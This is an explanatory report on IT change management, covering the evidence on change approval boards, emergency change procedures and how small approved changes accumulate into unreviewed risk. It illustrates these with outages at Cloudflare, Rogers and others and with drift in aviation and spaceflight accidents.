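A board that approves every change could still be useful, because engineers who expect hard questions about rollback may write a proper rollback plan before the meeting or drop a doubtful proposal. The approval rate doesn't show whether the board has this effect, rubber-stamps proposals, or reviews teams that would have prepared just as well without it.

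Some of the FCA's other results support careful oversight. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had a lower proportion of changes that caused incidents. So did firms that drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to understand the effects of a change. But firms that released smaller changes more often also had higher success rates, and tended to have less old technology. With 23 firms, these influences are very hard to separate. The FCA also found a slightly higher failure rate at firms that described more of their work as DevOps, but drew no firm conclusion because the sample was so small.

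### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An organization could test whether its board prevents failures by assigning changes at random. Teams would prepare every major change as though it were going to the board. A computer would then send half the changes to the board and half to a reviewer on the same team. Staff who didn't know which route a change had taken would record whether it caused an incident and how serious the incident was. Changes too dangerous to assign at random could be excluded.

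Teams wouldn't know whether the board or a colleague would review a change until they had finished preparing it, so both groups of changes would be equally well prepared. Any difference in failures would come from the review itself. If there were no difference, the board's meeting would prevent no more failures than a colleague's review.

The board might still lead teams to prepare their changes more carefully, but measuring that effect would require another trial. The organization would randomly assign whole teams to have their changes reviewed by the board or not for the next six months, and tell them in advance which group they were in. If teams that expected review had fewer failures, but review made no difference in the trial of individual changes, the most likely explanation would be that expecting review deterred careless preparation.

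A trial like this needs many changes because failures are rare. If the failure rate under one route is the FCA's 3.8%, the organization would need about 1,200 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a reduction of a quarter would take about 5,600 in each group. If the FCA's total for major changes covers its 23 main firms, they averaged around 3,000 each a year. A typical firm in the sample could therefore detect a halving within a year, but would need to pool its results with several others to detect a much smaller reduction. The trial of whole teams would need even more changes, because changes by the same team tend to succeed or fail together.

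An organization could also run an easier test by adding fake proposals with known flaws, such as a rollback plan that relies on a backup nobody has made, to the board's agenda without telling the board, and counting how many it catches. Someone would have to make sure that engineers didn't carry out any fake the board approved. This wouldn't measure how many real failures the board prevents, but if the board missed nearly all the planted flaws, it would be hard to argue that it prevents many.

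### What DORA would put in place of external approval

DORA's online guide to change approval, which still relies on the 2019 survey, recommends moving the checks into the team's daily work.

The engineer first writes the change in a version control system, which stores every version of the code and records who wrote it. The change should be small, such as changing the charge for one region. The system then runs automated tests, for example to check that an order to Scotland still costs the right amount. If a test fails, the engineer fixes the problem before doing anything else.

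A colleague on the same team reads the change and either approves it or asks for corrections. In DORA's approach, this review meets the requirement for separation of duties, because someone other than the author approves the change and the system keeps an authenticated record of who approved it and when. An auditor can look up the approval for any line of code, which meeting minutes would not usually allow. Pair programming, in which two engineers write the change together, can serve the same purpose.

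Peer review also has weaknesses. A junior engineer may hesitate to reject a senior colleague's work, and two teammates can share the same blind spot. The FCA describes both manual testing and peer review as prone to human error. DORA suggests adding automatic limits that apply even to approved changes, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount. It also advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny, which somewhat resembles the sorting of changes by risk that ITIL already recommends.

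The next step is gradual rollout. The software might first send 10% of the shop's customers to the new version. If the measurements show no problems, it raises the share in steps until everyone has the new version. Engineers call this a canary deployment, and the FCA uses the same 10% split to explain it.

Monitoring software compares the two groups throughout. With automatic rollback, it moves everyone back to the old version, without anyone having to step in, if, say, failed orders in the new group exceed a limit the team set beforehand. A board tries to predict whether a change will fail, whereas gradual rollout tests the change on a few customers first, so that a failure harms only them. That is a large advantage when systems are too complicated for anyone to predict well.

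A gradual rollout works less well for rare faults. Suppose the new version breaks one order in 10,000. If it handles 1,000 orders before the rollout widens, the fault has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all. Raising that to 95% takes about 30,000 orders, and more if other faults cause similar errors. A small shop might need months to receive that many.

Rollback can't undo everything. Returning to old code doesn't recall an email, retrieve a payment or restore data that the new code deleted. Swedbank, for example, had trouble correcting its own error. Larger firms also told the FCA that changes required by regulation are hard to break into small pieces because their specifications vary and their deadlines are fixed.

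The evidence for this replacement is encouraging, but it comes mostly from the same kinds of study as the evidence against boards. In DORA's 2019 survey, 69% of elite performers had automated deployment to production, against 17% of low performers, and 57% had linked their deployment tools to production monitoring, against 13%. Of the financial firms that released changes at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated their deployments, and the FCA found that firms with more automation and more frequent releases had higher success rates. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* found that firms with highly evolved DevOps practices were nearly three times as likely to have highly effective change management. None of these studies assigned automation at random, and well-run firms with modern systems probably find automation easier to adopt.

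IT Revolution's *DevOps and CAB* (2023), a conference presentation, describes how the restaurant chain Wendy's worked with Google Cloud, identified its change advisory board as the main constraint on software delivery, and then switched to a much simpler approval process. The summary of the talk mentions faster, higher-quality delivery but gives no failure rates from before and after the switch, so other companies can't tell from it whether the new process was as safe.

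An organization can make its approval process clearer without first settling whether board review prevents failures. DORA found that a clear process was associated with better performance, even when the process was a traditional one. It takes little effort to tell engineers which changes need approval, who approves them and how long approval usually takes.

### The work left for a board

DORA would keep the CAB but have it stop approving individual changes. The board would instead help teams coordinate and improve their processes, and it would settle the larger business decisions. For example, it might decide whether to launch a product before Christmas with less testing than the engineers would like. That decision trades revenue against risk, and a colleague reviewing the code has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

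Coordination was also the best argument for boards to begin with. Peer review and automated tests would do little for the payroll team whose backups depend on another team's switch. If the FCA is right that many boards already coordinate changes much as flight control coordinates planes, DORA's proposal would remove their power to reject changes, which some boards never used in 2019.

Forrester takes a fairly similar view. It points out that the *Accelerate* research compared centralized with decentralized approval, and didn't test whether an organization should have a change process at all. Forrester also found that organizations adopting agile methods, which favour small and frequent releases, were more likely than others to consider their change process essential for coordination. Many of them presumably still needed a way to find out what other teams were doing.

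## What happens when a change cannot wait for approval?

Emergency changes go through a shortened process in which staff do some of the usual checks quickly beforehand and the rest once the change is live. Teams that have only missed a deadline are also tempted to use this process.

### Declaring the emergency

Someone first has to decide whether the change qualifies as an emergency. The IRS limits emergency changes to work that can't wait because of a serious (Priority 1 or 2) incident or because service is about to degrade badly. The University of Adelaide's *Emergency Change Management Process* has similar criteria, but a request to repair a fault should also come with a Priority 1 or 2 incident logged by the service desk. Reviewers can then check the request against a record that didn't come from the team asking for the change.

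A newly announced security flaw may not have caused an incident yet. Adelaide covers this case by also accepting requests for changes that would prevent a major impact staff expect, though an expected impact is harder to verify than an outage that has already happened.

Some definitions of an emergency change are much looser. Wayne State University's *Change Management Process* (2026) includes changes made outside a system's maintenance window, so a change can count as an emergency without being urgent.

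### Who can approve it at night

The emergency procedure in UCF IT (2023) depends on the time of day. During business hours, the engineer files a request, gets the change manager's approval, and phones members of the emergency board until at least two answer. They then hear the case in an online meeting and vote. Outside business hours, the manager on duty can approve the change alone "if comfortable", or call the board, so one person's agreement can be enough instead of the three needed during the day.

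Other universities require less formal approval. Emory University's *Change Management Process Guidelines* let a technical manager or director approve an emergency change by text message. Virginia Tech recommends writing the authority into the job descriptions of the administrators who run each system, so that they can restart a failed database without waking anyone to approve it.

WashU IT, at Washington University in St. Louis, requires a representative of each functional area to approve an emergency change within 24 hours, but staff can go ahead without waiting for them. In BYU's *Change Toolkit*, a service manager approves the change and the emergency board approves it afterwards. Virginia Tech calls the later signature a "posthoc acknowledgment", which is more accurate than "approval" because the change has already been made.

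### Minimum tests and temporary access

*Emergency Modifications*, archived guidance for US bank examiners, shortens the request, evaluation and approval steps but still calls for banks to test emergency changes beforehand whenever possible. The IRS wants staff to assess the risks as far as practicable before the change and finish the assessment later. It also requires a validated way to roll back or recover, with no exception for emergencies.

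Virginia Tech also tells staff to change only what the emergency requires. A team fixing a flaw on the payroll server would install only the patch for that flaw and leave other pending updates for a normal change. The team then has less to test, and less to undo if the patch fails.

None of these policies lists the minimum tests. A sensible minimum for a patch would be to install it on one server and confirm that the server restarts and works correctly before patching the others.

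How much more to test an urgent change depends on the danger of waiting. Suppose another hour of testing a security patch would cut the chance of an outage from 4% to 2%, and an outage would cost $500,000. The extra hour would then save $10,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $5 million, the extra testing is worthwhile as long as the chance of a break-in during that hour is below 0.2%. The chance may well be higher when attackers are already using the flaw against similar organizations.

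An engineer making an urgent change may also need access that the job doesn't normally include. Engineers call getting this access "breaking the glass", as with a fire alarm. *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, describes procedures that let certain staff raise their own privileges to deal with a severe incident.

At night, the same person may write, approve and install a fix. The IRS allows this if there are "compensating controls" and staff document and justify the exception. One such control would be to log every command the engineer types and have a colleague read the log in the morning. It also makes sense for emergency access to expire automatically, because an engineer who has worked all night can easily forget to give it up.

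### Reviewing a change that is already live

Wayne State lets staff record an emergency change after making it, which it doesn't allow for any other type of change. The IRS wants the record created as soon as practicable and linked to the incident. If nobody records the change, it causes configuration drift, meaning the system no longer matches its documentation.

The IRS then requires a post-implementation review of every emergency change, including the successful ones. A prompt review can catch a problem before it causes harm. Suppose an engineer stops the payroll software from crashing by switching off its check for duplicate payments. Everything seems fine by morning, but employees could be paid twice on payday. A reviewer who asks what the check was for can have it restored before then. If the review happens a month later, it can only help recover the money.

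Undoing the change isn't always safe. Removing a security patch reopens the flaw, so reviewers have to compare the risks of keeping the patch and removing it. They may keep it for now and plan a better fix as a normal change.

Reviewers can also finish the risk assessment, look for the same fault on other servers and confirm that the engineer's extra access has ended. They can ask whether the change was really an emergency.

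### When poor planning becomes urgency

The rules for normal changes give teams a reason to exaggerate how urgent their work is. WashU IT's board meets on Wednesdays and considers changes for the following week or later. A team that misses a meeting has to wait for the next one and can't start work until the Monday after that, 12 days after the meeting it missed. If the team calls the work an emergency, it can start at once.

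UCF IT explicitly forbids reclassifying a normal change as an emergency because it was submitted too late for the board. WashU IT and Emory have a separate "expedited" type for urgent work that isn't a repair, and WashU IT's version explicitly covers missed board deadlines. If people use this type, the emergency figures stay accurate. At Emory, an expedited change needs 24 hours' notice and approval from a technical manager, the change manager and the board, while an emergency change needs approval from one manager. The requirement to tie an emergency change to an incident is the main obstacle to choosing that easier route.

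Mislabelled urgency isn't confined to universities, and the work that led to the Optus outage in Australia carried an "urgent" label.

Poor planning can cause a real emergency. If a website's certificate expires and users can't get in, the web team should replace it immediately. But the team could have known the expiry date from the day it installed the certificate. A review should be able to conclude both that the emergency change was justified and that the team should have replaced the certificate before it expired.

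One way managers can look for misuse is to check the share of changes that staff call emergencies. In the FCA's review of British financial firms, emergency changes made up 3–5% of the total in 2019, or more than 33,000, but some firms put almost 20% of their changes in this category. Wayne State's target is below 10%. These shares are hard to compare, partly because they depend on what else an organization records. A department with 50 emergency changes and 450 normal ones has a share of 10%. If it starts recording 500 standard changes too, the share falls to 5% even if planning hasn't improved. A high share can also reflect old equipment, which the FCA linked to more emergency changes.

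The failure rate is even harder to interpret. In the FCA's data, 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The gap could be chance, but one would expect hurried work to fail noticeably more often. The FCA suggested that staff might not have logged a new incident because one was often open already, or that people take more care in an emergency. The rate could also be low because staff were misusing the emergency category for ordinary changes. If real emergency changes fail 4% of the time and ordinary ones 1%, a category made up of five-sixths ordinary changes will have a failure rate of 1.5%.

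Counting emergency requests by team is probably more revealing, especially if the form records when the team first knew about the work. A team that makes five emergency upgrades a year after knowing about each one for months is avoiding the board, whereas a team that patches a flaw the day after it is announced had little choice.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

An urgent fix can lead to an outage even when it is released carefully. In early December 2025, news broke of a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare runs a firewall that holds each incoming request in memory while checking it for attacks. To protect customers who used React, its engineers began raising the amount of each request the firewall could hold from 128 KB to 1 MB. They released this change gradually.

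During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off. They made this second change through a different system, which updates every server within seconds instead of gradually. Switching off the tool triggered a bug that had been in the code for years, in an older version of the software that passes requests to websites. The affected servers began returning errors instead of web pages.

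According to a timeline Cloudflare (2025) published the same day, the change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic recovered a minute later. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, so the 25-minute outage was roughly equivalent to losing all traffic for seven minutes. If the change had gone to 1% of servers first and stayed there for the full 25 minutes, the equivalent loss would have been about four seconds.

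The engineers had followed a well-defined standard procedure for disabling a firewall rule, and it had worked several times before. But nobody had used it on this type of rule, which runs a further set of rules, so the earlier successes were little evidence that it would work this time. A board would probably have approved the change too, since switching off an unneeded test tool sounds harmless.

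Cloudflare had already suffered an outage of more than two hours on 18 November, also after a configuration change that reached its whole network at once. It was reviewing the fast configuration system when the second outage happened. Afterwards it temporarily locked down changes to its network and committed to releasing configuration gradually, as it already did with software. It acknowledged that near-instant deployment, though often useful, is "rarely necessary".

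In 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished this work. A new system called Snapstone rolls out configuration changes gradually and can roll them back automatically. A server that receives configuration it can't read now keeps the last version that worked, where possible.

Cloudflare also changed its emergency access because, during both outages, security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed and some internal systems had failed along with the network. It built backup authorization methods for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare judges that the reforms would have prevented both outages. This is plausible for the December one, because the bug would have appeared on the first vulnerable servers the change reached.

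### Urgent patching in November 2026

Cloudflare was responding to one flaw, but by late 2026, AI was finding flaws so fast that many organizations had to install urgent patches for several at once. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others.

The NSA lost an internal network it uses for classified communications. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed urgent patching, according to the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). AI had helped find widespread flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and Clayton said some systems did "not come back up" after staff patched them. The network seemed to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage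 of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The NSA itself said the network went down "during scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true if staff installed urgent patches in a planned maintenance window. If so, the work may never have gone through an emergency process. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, cited a source who confirmed Clayton's explanation, but reported that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw.

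The other outages are even weaker evidence. The government and several of the affected companies said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI didn't cause its outage. It traced the outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to deploy in the summer, and even a slow rollout can miss a defect that stays hidden for months.

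The NSA and Wall Street executives told members of Congress that patches for AI-discovered flaws had caused the outages, according to a newspaper report cited in *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It's Finding Too Many Things* (Gil, 2026). However, Clayton testified that the incidents were unrelated, according to *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026).

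Even if hurried patching caused some of the outages, patching more slowly might be worse. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, accepted that faster patching could cause more outages but called the pace vital for security. Google reported the same month that attackers were using AI to work out from patches which flaws had been fixed. If so, publishing a patch increases the danger to everyone who hasn't installed it.

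### A stricter gate or a faster normal path

When teams misuse the emergency path or emergency changes fail, organizations can either make that path harder to enter, for example by requiring an incident number and reviewing every use, or speed up the normal path. DORA recommends speeding up the normal path so that it is "fast and reliable enough" to handle emergency changes too.

| Situation | Stricter emergency gate | Faster normal path |
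|---|---|---|
| A team misses the board's weekly deadline | The team has to wait | There is no weekly deadline to miss |
| Attackers are using a flaw | Each extra check adds delay | The patch goes through the usual automated tests and gradual rollout, only sooner |
| The release system itself is down | Someone can still authorize a manual repair | Engineers can't use the path |
| What it takes | A rule and someone to enforce it | Automated tests, gradual rollout and automatic rollback |

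Making the normal change process faster removes most of the reason to bypass it, whereas stricter controls make bypassing it harder. Changes that go through the faster process are also still tested, and engineers working at 3 a.m. can follow a procedure they use every day instead of having to remember an unfamiliar one.

Every organization still needs an emergency path, since the normal one may be part of what has broken. Cloudflare's reforms addressed both paths. They put configuration changes through gradual rollout and gave more staff a tested way to get access when the usual tools fail. Once a normal change takes an hour instead of a week, an organization can also set strict conditions for using the emergency path, because few changes will genuinely need it.

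The faster path is the better long-term aim, although none of this evidence compares the two remedies directly. The firms that would benefit most from it will also have the most trouble building it. In the FCA's data, firms with more old technology tended to make more emergency changes and had adopted less of the modern tooling that a fast path needs, so many of them will have to start with the gate.

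## How do small approved changes add up to a large unreviewed one?

Reviewers usually examine an emergency change afterwards, but they often don't review a standard change that succeeds, because they have already approved every change of its kind. They may have pictured one use of the procedure, while staff may use it dozens of times. Even if each use follows the template exactly, together they can add up to a change the reviewers would have rejected.

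### Forty requests for one more server

Suppose a company keeps its customers' card payments in a database, behind a firewall that lets only five internal servers connect: two for the online checkout and one each for refunds, accounts and backups. The company's change advisory board reviewed and approved this setup when the database went live, so the baseline is five servers.

Other teams soon want payment data too, and the board approves a template for letting one more internal server reach the database. An engineer confirms that the server has its latest patches and a named owner, adds its address to the firewall, checks that it can connect and closes the record. Removing the address would take a minute. Over two years, staff use the template 40 times, and the number of servers with access grows from 5 to 45.

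An engineer handling one of these requests has little reason to object. The server belongs to the company, a team has a real use for the data, and the same change has never caused an incident. Later requests look smaller than earlier ones if the engineer compares them with current access. Adding a sixth server increases access by 20%, while adding a 45th increases it by about 2%. The engineer would have to compare the total with the original five servers to notice that access has grown ninefold.

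Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of taking over each server in a year, independently of the others. With five servers, they have a 4.9% chance a year of gaining at least one route to the payments. With 45 servers, the chance is 36%, although each request added less than one percentage point.

Someone reviewing all 40 requests together would have asked different questions. Would the board have agreed to all 45 servers if someone had asked for them on the first day? Does a server that draws sales charts need card details, or only daily totals? Should the servers connect directly to the database, or go through one service that gives each team only what it needs? Which servers are still in use? Can the database cope if they all get busy at once? If it accepts 200 connections and each server can open ten, the company could run out of connections once it has 21 servers, though that might not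 happen until the busiest day of the year.

The record of 40 successes is good evidence that engineers can open the firewall without breaking anything, but nobody doubted that, and the record can't be used to answer any of these questions.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

Small changes can build up in four ways, and a team that guards against one of them may still miss the others.

**Steps in one direction add up.** If each of *n* changes moves a system by *d*, they can move it by

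*n* × *d*

In the example, *d* is one server, so 40 changes add 40 servers. Access tends to grow because teams ask for access they lack but have little reason to ask for its removal when they no longer need it. If staff were as likely to remove a server as to add one, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically end up only about √40, or six, servers from where it started.

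Limiting the size of each change doesn't limit their combined effect. If staff can raise a setting by up to 10% of its current value without a review, eight 10% increases will more than double it.

**Changes interact.** The number of pairs among *n* changes is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

so 40 changes make 780 pairs. For example, one change might tell a web server to retry any failed request three times. Another might tell the database to drop any request that takes longer than two seconds. Either is sensible alone. Together, they mean that when the database slows down, the web server can send it up to four times as many requests, which slows it further.

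Engineers will have tested few of the 780 pairs on purpose. The live system does run all the changes together, so a pair that causes trouble in everyday conditions will probably come to light quickly. The pairs that stay hidden are those that only matter in unusual conditions, such as a sudden rush of customers. If one pair in 1,000 were harmful, and independently of the rest, the chance of having at least one would rise like this:

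| Changes | Pairs | Chance of at least one harmful pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4% |
| 40 | 780 | 54% |
| 80 | 3,160 | 96% |

The rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, but whatever the rate, doubling the number of changes roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

**Exposure grows.** If each change has a chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* changes is

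1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,000 changes have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. The average firm in the FCA's review made 35,000 changes a year, so it would have had about 35 failures at that rate and about 560 at the 1.6% rate the regulator found. A year of individually low-risk changes is therefore not low-risk. If a single flaw can make many changes fail at once, failures will cluster, with more quiet months and some much worse days.

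**The original assessment ages.** Suppose that each month there is a chance *q* that something the reviewers relied on stops being true. The chance that their assessment still holds after *t* months is

(1 − *q*)^*t*

With *q* at 3%, it is 48% after two years. When the board approved the firewall template, "internal" might have meant a machine in the company's own locked data centre. A year later the company moves some systems to rented servers and counts those as internal too. The template now covers machines the board never considered, even though its wording hasn't changed.

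Changes made by suppliers may also be a cause. Most firms in the FCA's review didn't track them, although such changes accounted for 22% of the supplier incidents that financial firms reported to the regulator in 2019.

A team that tracks its failure rate will notice growing exposure because failures keep happening, but it may get no such warning from a series of changes that all push a system in the same direction. The payment database could have no recorded failures until an attacker breaks into the 38th server.

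### How a project becomes a series of standard changes

Perhaps nobody planned the 45 connections. If 40 teams each asked for one server, nobody proposed the total, so there was no overall proposal to review.

Perhaps more often, a plan exists but the people approving the changes never see it. Suppose a company decides to give its managers live sales figures instead of overnight ones. A project manager divides the work into tasks and gives each to the team that normally handles it. One team sets up reporting servers, another creates accounts, and the network team receives a series of requests, each to connect a server to the payment database. The network team has a template that fits these requests, so it correctly uses it. The executives who approved the project's budget may assume that engineers will review the security, while the engineers may assume that this review took place before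 the project was approved.

Firms in the FCA's review agreed that dependence on other projects was the most consistent risk factor in high-risk projects. Someone requesting approval to connect one server is unlikely to mention such a dependence, because it belongs to the project rather than the task.

Some teams deliberately split a large change into small pre-approved ones. Standard changes can skip the notice period, so a team with a deadline has a reason to look for templates that fit. A team that expects the board to reject its plan has a stronger reason. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a set of online course notes on safety, contrasts drift, which nobody plans, with this strategy, in which people choose an end state, expect resistance and divide the change into steps they hope opponents won't notice.

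The change records could contain the same 40 valid requests for 40 real servers in either case. The motive matters if managers are considering discipline, but an attacker would have the same 45 ways in in both cases. There seem to be no published figures on how often IT projects reach production this way, for either reason.

### If small releases are safer, why worry?

Many software engineers would object that teams should divide work into pieces, because small, frequent releases are safer than large, rare ones. The FCA's figures and DORA's surveys give this some support. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the high failure rate of major changes on their complexity and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts.

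Smaller releases make faults easier to find. If a website fails minutes after a release that contained one change, engineers have only that change to check. After a release with 40 changes, they may need six tests to find the faulty one, even if each test rules out half of those left. If the fault comes from two changes that are harmless separately, halving the list may split the pair, and then neither half will show the fault. Smaller releases are also easier to roll back, because engineers can undo one bad change without also losing 39 good ones.

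Splitting up a release doesn't necessarily make a failure less likely. Suppose a large release has a 10% chance of failing and the team splits it into 100 pieces. If the risk divides evenly, each piece has a 0.1% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one does is 9.5%, almost the same as before. But any failure will probably be smaller and quicker to reverse.

That benefit depends on something breaking soon after the change. None of the 40 firewall changes broke anything, so engineers had no fault to trace. Rollback is also harder than it looked. Each change was easy to reverse on its own, but undoing the latest would only reduce access from 45 servers to 44, and undoing all 40 would cut off reports and tools that staff throughout the company now rely on.

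The case for small releases explains how to deliver a change that an organization has decided to make. It doesn't establish that anyone made that decision. One large release at least requires someone to put all 40 connections in a single request. A company that switches to small releases loses that opportunity to review the overall direction and needs another. Even DORA would keep a board for larger business decisions. The company could decide once whether 45 servers should have access, then connect them one at a time.

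### Accidents that built up in small steps

Safety researchers have studied similar patterns in spaceflight, the military and aviation, where official inquiries left detailed records.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, compares the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Before Challenger's last flight, the rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on 14 of 24 flights, though the design allowed for no damage and every shuttle had come back. A flight with damage was sometimes followed by one with less or none, which persuaded engineers that they understood the problem. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people accept a departure from the standard so often that they come to see it as normal. In the Retro Report documentary *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she says that NASA "continually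 expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

NASA did review every launch, through a formal, adversarial, four-tier Flight Readiness Review that was open to all. But the senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for their analysis, and each finding that the damage was acceptable became part of the basis for the next assessment. Vaughan concludes that the review ratified the pattern instead of reversing it. Sending every request to the CAB may therefore not solve the payment-database problem, since a board that compares 45 servers with last week's 44 will probably approve the 45th.

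In April 1994, two US fighter jets patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook, a former military engineer, studied the accident and used the term "practical drift" for the way staff had gradually stopped working as the written procedures assumed. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes two of the departures from procedure. Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before any allied aircraft entered, but commanders had made an official exception for the helicopters, which often flew to a town just inside the zone. Nobody told the fighter pilots about the exception.

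The other departure was informal. Controllers on a radar plane were supposed to hand over each aircraft to a colleague when it entered the zone. They had got used to skipping this for helicopters, which usually stayed near the edge. On the day of the accident the helicopters flew deep into the zone, and the controller responsible for it didn't know they were there. Snook attributed the missing handover to a broken computer terminal that disrupted communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers wouldn't normally have made the handover anyway. If they are right, the shortcut mattered more than the terminal. Either departure might have been safe if the other protection had worked, which is the trouble with judging changes one at a time. (An unwritten shortcut is also harder to find than an approved exception, as with unrecorded changes to a computer.)

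Some researchers distrust such explanations. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) argues that they rest on theories with simplifying assumptions of their own. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, argues that people who vary from procedure are usually learning how to cope with uncertainty, and that the normal result is a "drift to success". Investigators also choose cases because they ended badly, so these cases can show that small steps sometimes lead to disaster, but not how often they do.

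Sidney Dekker, who did much to popularize the idea of drift, accepts part of this criticism. He points out that safe operations may involve as many departures from procedure as accidents do. But his *Why we need new accident models* uses the example of a crash that the official inquiry did link to gradual steps.

In January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board. A screw and nut in the aircraft's tail had worn out for lack of grease, and the pilots lost control. The aircraft type's original documents, from 1964, called for lubrication every 300 to 350 flight hours, and the manufacturer later recommended 600 to 900. The airline's own interval changed as follows:

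| Year | Flight hours between lubrications | Change from previous interval | Change since 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | | |
| 1987 | 500 | −29% | −29% |
| 1988 | 1,000 | +100% | +43% |
| 1991 | 1,200 | +20% | +71% |
| 1994 | 1,600 | +33% | +129% |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | +59% | +264% |

The lubrication interval grew in 1991 and 1994 without any change to the lubrication task itself. From 1988 the airline lubricated the screw at every eighth "A check", a routine inspection done every 125 flight hours. It then lengthened the gap between A checks to 150 hours, and later to 200. The task was still due at every eighth check, but that now meant every 1,600 hours. In 1996 the airline replaced this rule with a limit of eight months, or about 2,550 flight hours. It cited new guidance from the manufacturer, which allowed 3,600 hours, to justify the change. The people who drew up that guidance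 had not considered the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours.

Dekker's main finding is that each step that caused no visible harm became the starting point for the next. None of this broke the rules. According to *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, airlines normally adjust maintenance intervals this way, and the FAA had approved the extension. The inquiry found that the longer interval had made a missed or inadequate lubrication more likely to cause excessive wear. If one lubrication is missed, the screw goes 1,400 hours without fresh grease at a 700-hour interval and 5,100 hours at a 2,550-hour interval.

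A separate check measured thread wear, but the airline had also stretched its interval, from 5,000 flight hours in 1985 to about 9,550. Dekker adds that technicians didn't have to keep track of the measurements, so nobody could follow the wear from one check to the next. In September 1997 technicians measured the accident aircraft's wear at exactly the permitted limit. They measured again, got a better result and returned the aircraft to service. It crashed 28 months later, before its next check was due at 30 months.

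## What happened when a run of successes was taken as proof of low risk?

When a lubrication interval caused no visible harm, Alaska Airlines used it as the basis for a longer one. Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, built a similar rule into the software that rated its network changes. The software lowered a step's risk rating if the project's earlier steps had gone well. In July 2022, a change rated "Low" cut off more than 12 million customers for about 26 hours.

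Outages caused by the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 and the Australian telephone company Optus in 2025 also followed runs of successful changes. None of the three changes seems to have been a standard change in the strict sense. But each got lighter checks than it needed, in at least two cases partly because earlier changes had succeeded.

### Rogers: from High to Low in six phases

Rogers' mobile, home and business services all depended on one set of core routers, which directed traffic across the whole network. Distribution routers sent the core routers information about the routes data could take, and a filter limited how much they sent. In 2022 Rogers was upgrading the core in seven phases over several weeks. In the sixth phase, staff deleted the filter while cleaning up the distribution routers' configuration. The core routers then received so much routing information that they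 ran out of memory and processing power and crashed. The first failures came within two minutes of the deletion, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator.

Rogers had rated the first change in the series High risk and later ones Medium. By the sixth phase, an algorithm that factored in earlier successes had reduced the rating to Low. The change therefore didn't need extra scrutiny, higher-level approval or a laboratory test. Xona Partners found that this broke with industry norms, which call for close scrutiny and laboratory testing before anyone changes such a filter on a live network.

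Ron McKenzie, a Rogers executive, defended the engineer before a parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said the work had been "performed five times prior with no incident whatsoever", so nobody had reason to expect trouble.

Those five successes were probably less relevant than they sound, because phases of one project are not necessarily repetitions of the same job. The public version of Xona's review omits most details of the earlier phases, but if one of them had removed the same filter under the same conditions, the core would presumably have crashed then. Even five successful repetitions of an identical job would have been weak evidence of low risk, since they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

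Earlier successes can also lower only the estimated likelihood of a failure, not the damage it would cause. Every Rogers service ran through the core, so a failure there could take down all of them. Suppose Rogers had started with a 1% chance of a total outage and halved it after each of the five successes, which would be generous. The chance would have fallen to about 0.03%. But 12 million customers without service for 26 hours comes to 312 million customer-hours, so the expected loss would still have been almost 100,000 customer-hours, enough to justify a good deal of laboratory testing.

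The risk rating was also assigned before testing and determined whether testing was required, so a change wrongly rated Low skipped the test most likely to expose the error.

McKenzie said the unknown factor was that the core and distribution routers came from different manufacturers and handled the same routing standard differently. Xona Partners was more critical, noting that many network operators combine these two makes and that the practices for doing so are well documented. Operators had made errors with routing filters for years, and the industry had responded with safeguards, including a limit on how much routing information a core router will accept. Rogers hadn't set this limit, which could have prevented the outage even with the wrong risk rating and no test.

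### Finding the cause among several changes

Rogers had completed several changes in the same maintenance window. When the network failed, staff had to work out which one to undo. The incident team suspected two of them and at first concentrated on the core routers, although the fault was in the configuration of the distribution routers. The team took about 14 hours to find the cause.

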